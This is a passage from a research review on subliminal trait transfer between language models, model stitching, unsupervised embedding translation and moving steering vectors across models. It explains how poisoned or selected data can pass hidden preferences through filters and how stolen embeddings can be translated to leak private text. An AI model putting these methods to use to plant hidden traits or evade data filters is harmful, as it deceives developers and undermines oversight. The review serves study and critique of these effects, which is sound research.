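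In *Beyond Owls*, the letter-counting skill did not transfer to a model from another family. After training on the Qwen teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on the original Qwen's answers and 9.8% before training. Direct training on counting examples raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

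The different base may not be the only reason for the failure. The correct answers were spread evenly over the eleven numbers from 0 to 10, so guessing gives about 9%, and Nemotron therefore had no existing skill to strengthen. In another experiment in *Beyond Owls*, even a student with the teacher's own base failed to learn an entirely new skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, from sampled text. The student learned part of this skill, but only when trained on soft labels.

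However, Feng and colleagues repeated the counting experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, which initially answered only 10% of the questions correctly, and students that shared the teacher's base model still improved. This makes the change of base model the more likely explanation for Nemotron's failure. Weak transfer could still appear with more data, as it did in Llama, which needed far more than 11,000 examples.

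### Matching output heads

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, looked for the shared part that matters in a network small enough to take apart. They used the digit-recognition experiment from the previous section, in which a student learns to classify digits by matching a teacher's meaningless auxiliary outputs on random noise. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units, followed by two output heads. The class head turns the last hidden vector z into scores for the ten digits, and the auxiliary head turns the same vector into the meaningless outputs:

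class scores = Ω_C z + b_C

auxiliary outputs = Ω_A z + b_A

Earlier experiments gave the student all of the teacher's initial weights. Brockers and colleagues replaced one part of them at a time with new random weights:

| Part of the student with new random weights | Result |
|---|---|
| One or both hidden layers | Less transfer, but it returns when there are enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Very little transfer |
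| Class head | No better than guessing, however many auxiliary outputs there are |

Students that shared only the two heads with the teacher also learned to classify digits when they had one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher. Even a convolutional network, an architecture designed for images, learned this way. The student needed a suitable size, because very narrow networks could not reproduce the teacher's outputs and very wide ones overfitted the noise.

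A small example shows why the heads matter. Suppose the last hidden vector has two numbers, and the auxiliary head outputs their sum and the first minus the second. If the teacher's vector for some image is (2, 1), its auxiliary outputs are 3 and 1. Only (2, 1) gives these outputs, so a student that has the same auxiliary head and matches them must also arrive at (2, 1), no matter how its hidden layers started. If both models use the same class head, with the first number as the score for "7" and the second for "4", both answer "7".

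Suppose the student's auxiliary head subtracts the first number from the second instead. To output 3 and 1, the student must produce (1, 2), and the unchanged class head outputs "4". Using fewer auxiliary outputs constrains the student less. If the only output is the sum, (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0) all fit equally well. This helps explain why students with new hidden layers needed more auxiliary outputs.

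Brockers and colleagues also showed that transfer can fail even when the teacher and student start with identical weights. When they made the last hidden layer very wide, the teacher still classified digits well but the student did not. The main cause was that noisy training had changed the student's auxiliary head too much. When they held that head fixed, accuracy fell much more gradually.

Brockers and colleagues suggest that rows of the output matrix are the counterpart of separate heads, which a language model doesn't have. When a student learns from numbers, the rows for number tokens would act as the auxiliary head, and the rows for words such as "owl" would act as the class head because they determine how the student answers questions about animals. Two copies of one base model have identical rows, and a LoRA adapter that changes only the attention and feed-forward layers keeps them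 identical.

Transfer may be possible between independently pretrained models even though their output matrices differ, because the condition can be weaker than identical rows. In the small example, if the class head is changed along with the auxiliary head, so that it uses the second number as the score for "7", the student still learns the vector (1, 2) and again answers "7". More generally, if a student's heads are Ω_A Q and Ω_C Q, where Q is a rotation, and it learns the vector Qᵀz, it gives the same auxiliary outputs and class scores as the teacher. The two heads must have the same relation to each other as in the teacher, but they can be in different coordinates.

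Brockers and colleagues cite evidence that language models of one family often have similar relations between their token vectors, even when the vectors differ in length. That would allow some transfer between Pythia models with different seeds or sizes. If the theory holds for language models, differences in hidden layers would do little to prevent transfer within such a family. Brockers and colleagues leave open whether traits transfer between models with different tokenizers, but the Qwen-to-Llama result suggests that weak transfer is possible.

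The theory does not explain all of Tang and colleagues' results. Similarity between the token relations in two models is symmetric, so it cannot explain why transfer is sometimes strong in only one direction. A direct test would measure this similarity across many pairs of models and check whether it predicts transfer after accounting for how good each model is as a teacher and as a student.

### The claim that different seeds block transfer

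Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) drew a more reassuring conclusion about seeds in *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*. They trained tiny BERT models on artificial sentences built around three tokens. A public label recorded whether the first two tokens were equal, and a private label was a pseudorandom yes or no computed from all three. The teacher learned both labels, while the students learned only to match the teacher's public answers.

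Okatan and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the private label from each student's activations. They defined leakage as the probe's accuracy minus 0.5, the accuracy of guessing. They also measured how closely teacher and student agreed along the direction in which the teacher represents the private label. For this they used a form of centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks represent the same inputs.

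| Student's starting weights | Sentences used for distillation | Leakage | Agreement along the teacher's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the teacher | Same as the teacher's | 0.236 | 0.630 |
| Copied from the teacher | Different | 0.218 | 0.608 |
| New random weights, first seed | Same as the teacher's | 0.120 | 0.241 |
| New random weights, second seed | Same as the teacher's | 0.133 | 0.207 |
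| New random weights | Different | 0.200 | 0.248 |

The results only weakly support their conclusions that independent seeds make models resistant to subliminal transfer and that agreement along this one direction determines how much transfers.

The main problem is that Okatan and colleagues created the student with the same start by copying the teacher after it had learned the private label, so the label was in the student's activations before distillation began. A probe of the teacher had an accuracy of 0.719, which is a leakage of 0.219. The student's leakage of 0.236 therefore shows that distillation left the information in place, not that the student acquired it. In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, by contrast, the student starts as a copy of the model without the teacher's trait.

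The last row is also hard to reconcile with resistance. Its leakage of 0.200 means that the probe was right 70% of the time, nearly as often as for the copied student trained on different sentences. Okatan and colleagues still describe this leakage as close to chance. The row also contradicts the explanation based on agreement, because two students with almost equal agreement (0.241 and 0.248) had leakage of 0.120 and 0.200.

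Low agreement would be expected anyway, because the teacher and student have different coordinates. The direction comes from the teacher, and a student with new random weights could represent the private label just as clearly along another direction. The agreement score would then be low even if the probe could detect the label.

Even the leakage of 0.120 may not have come from the teacher. The private label depends entirely on the three tokens, so a probe may recover part of it from any network that represents those tokens. Probing a student whose teacher never learned the private label would show how much can be recovered this way. The experiment therefore does not establish that different seeds block subliminal learning, and the tests on Pythia and OLMo give direct evidence that different seeds only weaken it.

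### Ordinary text and selected preference pairs

Traits cross between families more readily in natural language than in numbers, as Feng and colleagues note in their summary of earlier work. One way to do this does not even require the teacher to write anything. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) introduces logit-linear selection, which chooses examples from an existing preference dataset. Each example contains a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. A model π scores the example with and without a system prompt s that describes a trait, such as a love of owls:

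w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Suppose that without the owl system prompt, the preferred response has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, a difference of −2. With the prompt, they are −39 and −40, a difference of 1. The score is 1 − (−2) = 3, which means the prompt shifts the model towards the preferred response. The method keeps the highest-scoring examples and trains a student to favour their preferred responses.

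Students trained on such selections acquired particular preferences, took on a different persona, or answered in a language absent from the data. The same selection also worked on models with different architectures. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* attributes the effect to a simple linear structure in language models' log-probabilities. The effect may also occur across models because the responses are ordinary text. A love of owls may make certain topics or a certain tone more likely in many models, whereas its effect on three-digit numbers is largely arbitrary.

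Feng and colleagues also cite work by Andrew Draganov and colleagues, who showed that poisoned text can pass a preference to other model families even after filtering. Researchers disagree about whether the filtered text still contains readable traces of the preference. Arthur Conmy, and separately Helena Casademunt and colleagues, attribute the transfer between families to very subtle cues in the meaning of the text. If they are right, the models are learning in the ordinary way from hints that the filter missed, which doesn't require shared weights.

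Feng and colleagues found some support for this view in text from a teacher with a preference for Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word that hints at the religion without naming it, such as "grace" or "reverence". A second language model judged a sample of the answers that had passed the original filter, and rejected about half of those with such words and 2% of the others. They then generated new text with the same teacher and filtered it with the second model. In a single run with a rank-1 adapter, a student trained on this text named Catholicism about half as often. The remaining effect could come from cues that the second model also missed, or from a signal with no readable meaning.

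*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents a method for recovering a teacher's prompt. Given only number sequences, the method produced a prompt that named the correct animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also reliably recovered the prompt behind logit-linear selections. But in the number experiment, Qwen2.5-7B both wrote the sequences and interpreted them, so the result does not show that a person or an unrelated model could find the trait in the data.

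Repeating the search with an interpreter from another family would help separate the two kinds of signal, as would paraphrasing the text. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing destroys the signal between copies of one model. A preference conveyed by the meaning of a text should largely survive paraphrasing, although paraphrasing could also remove the subtlest cues.

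## Stitching and translating independently trained representations

The theory of Brockers and colleagues allows a trait to pass between models that use different coordinates, provided that the vectors inside each model are related to one another in the same way. Researchers can look for these shared relations directly by connecting two trained networks. Model stitching joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and measures how well the combination works. Translation converts one model's vectors into another model's coordinates, and recent methods do this without any examples that both models have processed.

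### Joining two halves

Suppose that network B supplies the first layers and network A the rest. A researcher freezes both parts and trains only a small map s between them, usually a linear one. If r stands for B's first layers, A_>ℓ for the layers of A after layer ℓ, and L for the error on a task, the stitching penalty is

min_s L(A_>ℓ ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A)

The stitching penalty is the error of the best stitched network minus the error of model A on its own. A penalty near zero means that A's later layers can use model B's vectors after a simple conversion.

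Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method and called the results "Franken-CNNs". They started from AlexNet, an image classifier that misclassifies 43% of the test photographs in ImageNet. They then replaced its first layers with those of three networks of similar structure. One of the three had learned from ImageNet, one from Places (a collection of photographed scenes) and one from both. With no map between the parts, the error was above 99%. A trained linear map gave these error rates:

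| Layers replaced | ImageNet network (%) | Mixed network (%) | Places network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| First two | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| First three | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| First four | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| First five | 50 | 52 | 65 |

The earliest layers were almost interchangeable, regardless of what the networks were trained on. Deeper layers were less interchangeable, especially when the training images differed, which fits the idea that these layers specialize in their network's task.

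In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used stitching to test whether successful networks all learn roughly the same thing. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random seeds, in several architectures, and stitched each pair at every layer. The error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. It rose by at most about 5 points when they stitched networks that had learned their features without labels to one trained on labels.

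Stitching can also show which of two representations is better, whereas CKA, a symmetric similarity score, can only show that they differ. Bansal and colleagues found that early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and that layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but layers from the narrow network did not improve the wide one. Appending a thousand random numbers to every vector also lowers CKA, but a stitch can ignore them. In one comparison, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 across layers while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. All of these tests used image models, and most paired networks with the same architecture.

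### How much of the work the map does

A low penalty is informative only if the map does little more than convert coordinates. Bansal and colleagues therefore kept their maps simple and ran a control in which the first layers came from an untrained network. The penalty in this control was high, particularly at deeper layers, so the map could not solve the task alone.

The control does not rule out subtler problems, as the toy networks from the start of the report show. At x = 2, network B's hidden units have the values (0, 2). A map that swaps the two numbers produces (2, 0), the same values network A's hidden units would have. A's output weights of 3 and 1 turn these into the correct answer, 6. A map that turns any pair (a, b) into (0, a + 3b) instead produces (0, 6), which differs from A's own hidden values, but A's output weights again give 6.

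This second map gives the correct output for every x, so its stitching penalty is also zero. But (0, 6) is the vector A would produce for x = −6. The map calculates B's final answer itself and sends it through the unit that A uses for negative numbers.

Something similar happens in real networks. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitches between small image classifiers could reach high accuracy even when they joined a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of the other. They suspect that the map finds vectors that differ from those the receiving layers normally receive but happen to give similar results. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that, when comparing layers within one network, stitching often gave a layer a higher similarity score with another layer than with itself.

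The paper attributes the misleading results to how researchers train the map. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes task loss matching, which trains the map to make the stitched network's final output correct, from direct matching, which fits the map to reproduce the receiving network's own vectors at that layer. In the toy example, the two maps have the same task loss, but direct matching favors the first because the squared distance from (2, 0) is 0 for its vector and 40 for the second's. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* found that direct matching avoided the misleading results.

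Direct matching can be too strict, however, because it penalizes every difference between the vectors, including differences that the later layers ignore (*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, 2025). For example, Lenc and Vedaldi had earlier fitted maps that undo the effect of turning a photograph upside down. From the third layer onwards, maps fitted to the vectors reproduced them more accurately, but maps trained on the classification task gave far fewer errors. *Grounding Functional Similarity* proposes a compromise in which the stitched network must imitate the receiving network at every layer from the join to the last one before the output.

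Results from flexible maps therefore need a comparison that can show whether the map alone produced them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, used small nonlinear networks as maps to stitch together models that predict how a simulated environment responds to actions. The stitched models succeeded in 72% to 90% of attempts at a maze task. In a harder task, success ranged from 0% to 64%, and the two worst results came from stitches that took their first layers from the weakest model. The maps could not make up for what those layers lacked, which is some evidence that the maps alone did not produce the successes elsewhere. Testing a stitch from an untrained model would strengthen this evidence. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) recommends this test as a measure of unwanted learning by the map.

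### Describing items by their similarity to anchors

Stitching requires training a new map for every pair of networks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid this by changing how they describe each item. They choose a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and replace an item's vector e(x) with a list of its similarities to them:

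r(x) = ( cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k)) )

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose that one model represents "owl", "bird" and "night" by the vectors in the second column below, and that another model's coordinates are the same but rotated by 90 degrees:

| Item | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| "owl" | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| "bird" (anchor) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
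| "night" (anchor) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Relative representation of "owl" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The two models' vectors for "owl" look unrelated, but their relative representations are identical because a rotation leaves every angle unchanged. Stretching all the vectors equally also preserves the angles. Shifting them changes the angles, so the method works best if the vectors are centred on zero. The relative representation has one number per anchor, so the two models' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions.

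The method also recovered much of the structure that real models share. Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, using 300 anchors. The average cosine similarity between each word's two vectors rose from 0.01 to 0.86. They also trained a classifier on relative representations of English reviews and tested it, without further training, on reviews in other languages processed by different models. Its F1 score was 90 in English, 83 in Spanish, 78 in French and 66 in Japanese. With ordinary vectors, the scores for the other languages were between 44 and 54, about chance level.

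Losses were larger in some combinations of image models. One ImageNet classifier scored 76 with the model it was trained on and 38 with another. The approach requires both models to process the same anchors, or known counterparts such as translated sentences. The later layers must also be trained on relative representations, so the approach cannot directly connect the halves of two ordinary language models.

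### vec2vec

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that removes the need for shared examples. It works on text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that search engines can find passages with similar meanings. In the paper's scenario, an attacker has a stolen database of vectors but not the original texts or the model that produced the vectors. The attacker knows that the texts are in English and can run a different embedding model on other English texts.

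The translator has three kinds of parts, all of them small neural networks. Input adapters A₁ and A₂ bring vectors from the two models into a shared space, a common network T processes them there, and output adapters B₁ and B₂ convert the results back. To translate from model 1 to model 2, vec2vec computes

F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

Since no correct translations are available, Jha and colleagues train all the parts together on four indirect goals:

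- **Adversarial loss.** Other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them. Separate discriminators do the same in the shared space, where vectors from the two models should be indistinguishable.
- **Reconstruction.** A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model's space should come back unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency.** A vector translated to the other model and back should also return unchanged.
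- **Vector space preservation.** Translation should keep the similarities between pairs of vectors.

The last goal, vector space preservation, rules out an error that the other goals can allow. Suppose the texts are about cats, dogs and cars in equal numbers. A translator could swap two groups, mapping texts about dogs to the region for cars and texts about cars to the region for dogs. If the regions have similar shapes, the discriminators would detect little difference, and a reverse translator with the same error would return every vector to its starting point. But the vectors for cats and dogs would no longer be close together. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of vector space preservation, cycle consistency or the discriminators in the shared space from one translator, its matching accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

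They trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. The main tests used GTR, which Google built on its T5 model, three models built on BERT (E5, GTE and Stella), and Granite, built on RoBERTa. For each translated vector, they checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same text. The table gives examples, along with the accuracy without any translation:

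| Translation | Average cosine similarity to the correct vector | Correct match ranked first | Without translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella (both BERT) | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0% |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 0% |
| CLIP to Granite | 0.74 | 72% | Different lengths |
| CLIP to GTE | 0.75 | 0% | Different lengths |

Across the 20 translations among the five main models, cosine similarity ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and accuracy from 82% to 100%. Six of the 20 connect two models built on BERT, whose untranslated vectors already matched 99% to 100% of the time. The evidence for translation therefore comes from the other 14, in which untranslated vectors matched no more often than chance.

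Translations to and from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, were much worse. The last two rows show that cosine similarity is a poor measure of success. The translation to GTE had a slightly higher cosine than the one to Granite but never found the right text. Vectors from the same embedding model often point in broadly similar directions, so even a wrong vector can have a high cosine.

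Training was also unreliable. Jha and colleagues ran 15 random seeds for a pair of related models and 15 for an unrelated pair. Accuracy reached 80% in 14 of the related runs but only three of the unrelated ones. The main results come from the best of several runs, and an attacker without matching texts could not easily tell which run was best. Each full run took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Accuracy for GTE to GTR fell from 92% with a million GTE vectors to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000.

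### Matching clusters instead

A simpler method soon did better. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, assumed that the translation is close to a rotation and dispensed with adversarial training. The method has four steps:

1. Group the vectors of each model into about 20 clusters, which should correspond to recurring topics.
2. Find the pairing of clusters that makes the similarities between clusters agree best across the two models.
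3. Describe every vector by its similarities to the paired clusters, as in a relative representation, and use these descriptions to find approximate counterparts.
4. Fit a rotation to the counterparts, use it to find better ones, and repeat.

To see how the second step works, suppose that in both models the similarity is 0.8 between cats and dogs, 0.2 between dogs and cars, and 0.1 between cats and cars. The method scores a pairing by multiplying the similarity of each two clusters in one model by the similarity of their counterparts in the other, then adding the products. The correct pairing scores 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.69. Swapping dogs and cars lowers the score to 0.20, but swapping cats and dogs lowers it only to 0.68. Broad differences are therefore easy to recover, but a little noise can cause the method to confuse similar topics. Dar reduces this risk by repeating the clustering 30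 times and combining the results.

With 60,000 texts, mini-vec2vec matched 96% to 100% of vectors correctly in all 20 translations, taking less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. In rare failures, accuracy fell to about 90%. Mini-vec2vec's success with a near-rotation agrees with McCann's results on Pythia models, although McCann fitted the rotation on text that both models had processed.

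Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, reran vec2vec and mini-vec2vec on ten pairs of text embedding models. They measured the share of wrong candidates that rank above the correct one, which is 0 for perfect matching and 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over runs, vec2vec scored 0.41 and mini-vec2vec 0.0003. Vec2vec's poor average is consistent with the many failed seeds that Jha and colleagues had reported. It reflects a problem with the training method more than with the claim that the models share a structure, since the simpler mini-vec2vec found that structure almost every time.

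### Images, captions and unlike data

Schnaus and colleagues tried to connect image models with separately trained language models. Their method, GeoWarP, also starts by pairing clusters, then alternates between pairing individual items and refitting the rotation. Across 21 combinations, it scored 0.154 on average, where lower is better, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec. Vec2vec usually scored close to chance. A score of 0.154 means that among 10,000 captions, about 1,500 wrong ones would rank above the right one. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with their captions, about six would. GeoWarP recovers the general subject of a picture but seldom its details.

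In most of these experiments, the two models process different examples from the same source. Dar's method explicitly assumes this, and a real attacker may not have such data. Three sets of results bear on what happens otherwise:

- Jha and colleagues applied translators trained on Wikipedia text to other material. For the 14 translations between unrelated text models, accuracy was 53% to 100% on tweets but only 1% to 60% on medical records. The records may also be harder to tell apart, because untranslated vectors from Stella and E5, which matched for 99% of the Wikipedia texts, matched for 59% of the records.
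- Schnaus and colleagues fitted GeoWarP to images from one collection and captions from another. The average score worsened from 0.154 to 0.236. They attribute most of the decline to one way of computing the caption vectors, which also did badly when images and captions came from the second collection.
- *SOTAlign* (2026) combines some matched images and captions with many unmatched ones. The further the unmatched data were from the matched data, the less they helped, with a correlation of −0.76 between distance and performance.

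Translation can therefore survive a difference in sources, but its quality depends on how much the sources have in common.

It is also hard to predict whether a translation will work. Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA predicted success well, accounting for 69% of the variation across pairs of models from seven scientific fields. But computing CKA requires matched examples, which the method is meant to avoid needing. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) proposes a check that needs no matched images and captions. To make the result more reliable, it also pools several image models and several text models before connecting the two groups.

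A few matched pairs of examples help a great deal. For one image model and one language model, GeoWarP used no pairs, and the older methods that could equal its result needed 100 to 500. Anyone who can run both models on the same text can create as many pairs as they like, so translation without pairs matters mainly when one of the models can't be run.

### Information about a text and traits of a model

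Translated embeddings can reveal a lot about the original texts. Jha and colleagues used an existing method to reconstruct text from translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed information such as names, dates and financial details from as many as 80% of the emails. This is a serious privacy risk for companies that store embeddings and assume nobody else can read them.

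Translating an embedding carries information about a text into the second model's coordinates, but it does not transfer a trait in the sense of the earlier sections. For example, the translated embedding of a text about loving owls will encode that the text concerns owls. The second model does not acquire a love of owls, because its weights stay the same, and an embedding model does not write text in which it could express a preference. The stitching experiments also provide little evidence about traits, because they measure only average task accuracy.

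Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, came closer to text generation. They fitted a linear map, with a constant shift, from one language model's final hidden vectors to another's, and passed the result to the second model's output matrix. This sometimes produced usable text, but they describe the ability as "far from universal". Even when it works, the first model does nearly all the processing and the second supplies only the last step. Any preference in the text would probably come from the first model, and the second model's own behavior would not change.

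A translation can change how a second model behaves only if it acts on the activations that model computes while generating text. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) fits maps between the activations of 42 pairs of language models and uses them for steering. Steering is more demanding than matching texts, because the translated direction must have the right effect on later layers.

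## Moving steering vectors, refusal directions and features between models

Moving a steering vector to another model leaves that model's weights unchanged, but it requires a translation between the two models' coordinates. The translation usually has the form

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the activations of models A and B on the same text, M is a matrix and b is a constant shift. Researchers run both models on ordinary text, record the activations at one layer of each, and choose the M and b that give the smallest squared error. The models can differ in width, because M need not be square, and even in tokenizer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connected models from three families by using only the activation at the last token of each of 12,800 texts, where both models have read the same characters.

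### Two rules for moving a direction

If a steering vector v moves model A from h_A to h_A + v, the corresponding activation in B moves by

M(h_A + v) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mv

The shift b cancels, so B needs the vector Mv.

A probe needs a different rule. It is a direction w that detects a trait or concept, because the score w·h_A tends to be higher when the concept is present. To use it on model B, one first has to estimate h_A from h_B with a reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. The score is then

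w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The last term is the same for every text and does not affect which texts score higher. B's probe is therefore Nᵀw.

Consider two models whose activations have only two numbers. B stores the same information as A, but in the opposite order and with A's first number doubled, so (3, 2) in A becomes (2, 6) in B. The later layers of A make the text more cheerful the more the first number exceeds the second. The cheerfulness score is the first number minus the second in A, and half the second minus the first in B. It is 1 in both cases here. In A, the steering vector (1, −1) raises it to 3. In B, the results are:

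| Vector added to B | B's activation | Cheerfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 6) | 1 |
| (1, −1), copied from A | (3, 5) | −0.5 |
| (−1, 2), translated with M | (1, 8) | 3 |

The copied vector makes B less cheerful, while the translated one has exactly the effect it had in A.

In A, (1, −1) is also the probe for cheerfulness, but the probe rule turns it into (−1, 0.5) instead of (−1, 2). Using (−1, 2) as a probe in B would rank activations incorrectly. It would score (2, 6) at 10 and (−1, 2) at 5, although their true cheerfulness scores are 1 and 2. The two rules agree if the map is a pure rotation, since N is then Mᵀ. They can disagree when the map stretches some directions more than others.

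### Steering larger models with vectors from smaller ones

In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), Han, Xu and colleagues made an early claim that steering can transfer between models. They learned a matrix that adjusts a model's output vectors to change its style, for example to make it less toxic, and reported that they could calculate an equivalent matrix for a model of another size without further training.

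Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) introduced Emb2Emb in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. It fits the map from the two models' token embeddings, which are the rows of their output matrices, without running either model. Models of one family usually share a tokenizer, so each row stands for the same token in both, and 100,000 tokens give 100,000 matched pairs.

Lee and colleagues suggest why a map between output matrices could also work on activations in the middle of a network. Adding a token's output vector to the final activation makes that token more likely, and the residual stream can carry a vector added earlier through to that point. Steering vectors also tend to lie near tokens related to their trait. After Lee and colleagues moved a vector for preferring immediate rewards from Llama3-8B to the 3B model, its nearest tokens included "simpler" and "immediate".

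Lee and colleagues steered Llama3-8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct and refusal. They gave the model pairs of answers and measured how likely it was to choose the one that showed the behaviour. As they increased the strength of a transferred vector, this likelihood mostly followed the same trend as with the 8B model's own vector. Vectors for toxic language also usually had similar effects when moved between sizes of GPT-2. In both families, tokens are arranged similarly in the output matrices of different-sized models. The arrangement was less similar across sizes of Gemma 2, which they did not include in the steering tests.

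Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) instead fitted a map on activations, using ten million tokens of text for the base models, in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They propose that such a map exists whenever two models share a tokenizer and training data. Vectors transferred from Gemma-2-2B made Gemma-2-9B write in French, use capital letters or mention dogs. In most of the multiple-choice tasks, the 9B model's preferences under transferred vectors correlated highly with its preferences under its own vectors. However, both runs used the same 9B model on the same questions, so the preferences would correlate even if neither vector had much effect. Comparing how far each vector moved the model from its unsteered answers would be more informative.

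Their formula, Mv + b, also differs from the rule above because it adds the shift b. This pushes the target model in the same extra direction whatever the trait. The transferred vectors still worked, perhaps because the shift was small compared with Mv.

### Gemma and the European languages

Transfer can be uneven even between two sizes of one family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained two maps together, one from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B and one back, with a penalty if a round trip changed the activation. They then built a steering vector for each of 20 European languages and counted how often the steered model answered English prompts in that language. These are some of the results for the 9B model:

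| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector moved from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

The German vector transferred almost fully and the Greek one hardly at all. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the transferred vector worked much better than the 9B model's own. The 9B model could evidently be steered towards these languages, so its own vectors for them must have been poor. A ratio of transferred to native performance would therefore be misleading, because it would make Italian look like a greater success than German.

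The Greek vector probably failed more because of the map than because the models lack shared structure. In the other direction, from 9B to 2B, it produced Greek in 48% of answers, compared with 85% for the 2B model's own vector. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on general web text and found that vectors for languages more common in that text transferred better. Fitting the map on multilingual text would test this explanation.

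Vectors that steer a model towards a particular answer format transferred less well. They come from the end of a chat prompt, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the map handles conversation markers badly because its training text contained none.

The Gemma transfer also needed some data from the target model. Chen and colleagues took only the steering direction from the source model. They set the activation along that direction to its usual value for text in the language, and they measured this value again in the target model.

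### Features and sparse autoencoders

The features of a sparse autoencoder, which McCann compared across Pythia models, can also move between models. Most features are inactive on any given text. For an activation h, feature i has a strength f_i:

f_i = σ(e_i · h + c_i)

h ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + b_d

The direction e_i detects the feature, and the feature adds d_i to the activation when active. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. One feature might respond to words for food, another to the last comma in a list.

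Moving a feature uses both transfer rules. The direction that detects the feature is a probe and becomes Nᵀe_i, while the direction the feature adds behaves like a steering vector and becomes Md_i. Chen and colleagues moved whole autoencoders between models this way. The share of variation that the autoencoder failed to explain rose from 17% to 52% between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, from 11% to 39% between GPT-2 small and medium, and from 21% to 42% between the two Gemma models. Some loss is unavoidable because the moved features cannot cover more dimensions than the small model has, which for Gemma is 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584.

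A moved autoencoder is still a better starting point for training than random weights. On Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation, counting the computation used to fit the map. This saving assumes that the small model's autoencoder already exists. Chen and colleagues estimate that training it takes about two thirds as much computation as training the larger one from scratch. A developer who needs only the larger autoencoder would therefore use more computation by training the small one first.

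To see which features transfer best, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a feature as structural if it was active on every version of a sentence and as semantic otherwise. They measured how closely each feature's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction agreed between the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very poorly. They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific concepts, which have no counterpart in a smaller model.

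A few features with known functions also kept them when moved from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Two that appear to regulate the model's confidence had the same characteristic properties in the larger model. Another still switched off an attention head, but it also activated a different one.

Bello and colleagues looked for a direct linear relation between the feature directions of two separately trained Gemma autoencoders. They report a much smaller error than for random matrices and conclude that the two sets are close to linearly related. The evidence is weak because their fit pairs features by index number, and there is no reason to expect separately trained autoencoders to number their features in the same order.

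The size of the reported error, about 114, is also a problem. If each of the 16,384 directions has length 1, as is usual in such autoencoders, the whole matrix has a norm of 128, and the error would leave 79% of the squared norm unexplained. With 3,584 predictors for 16,384 rows, the fit would leave about 78% unexplained even if the directions were unrelated. Random matrices could have larger errors simply because their entries are larger.

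### Probes and steering vectors across families

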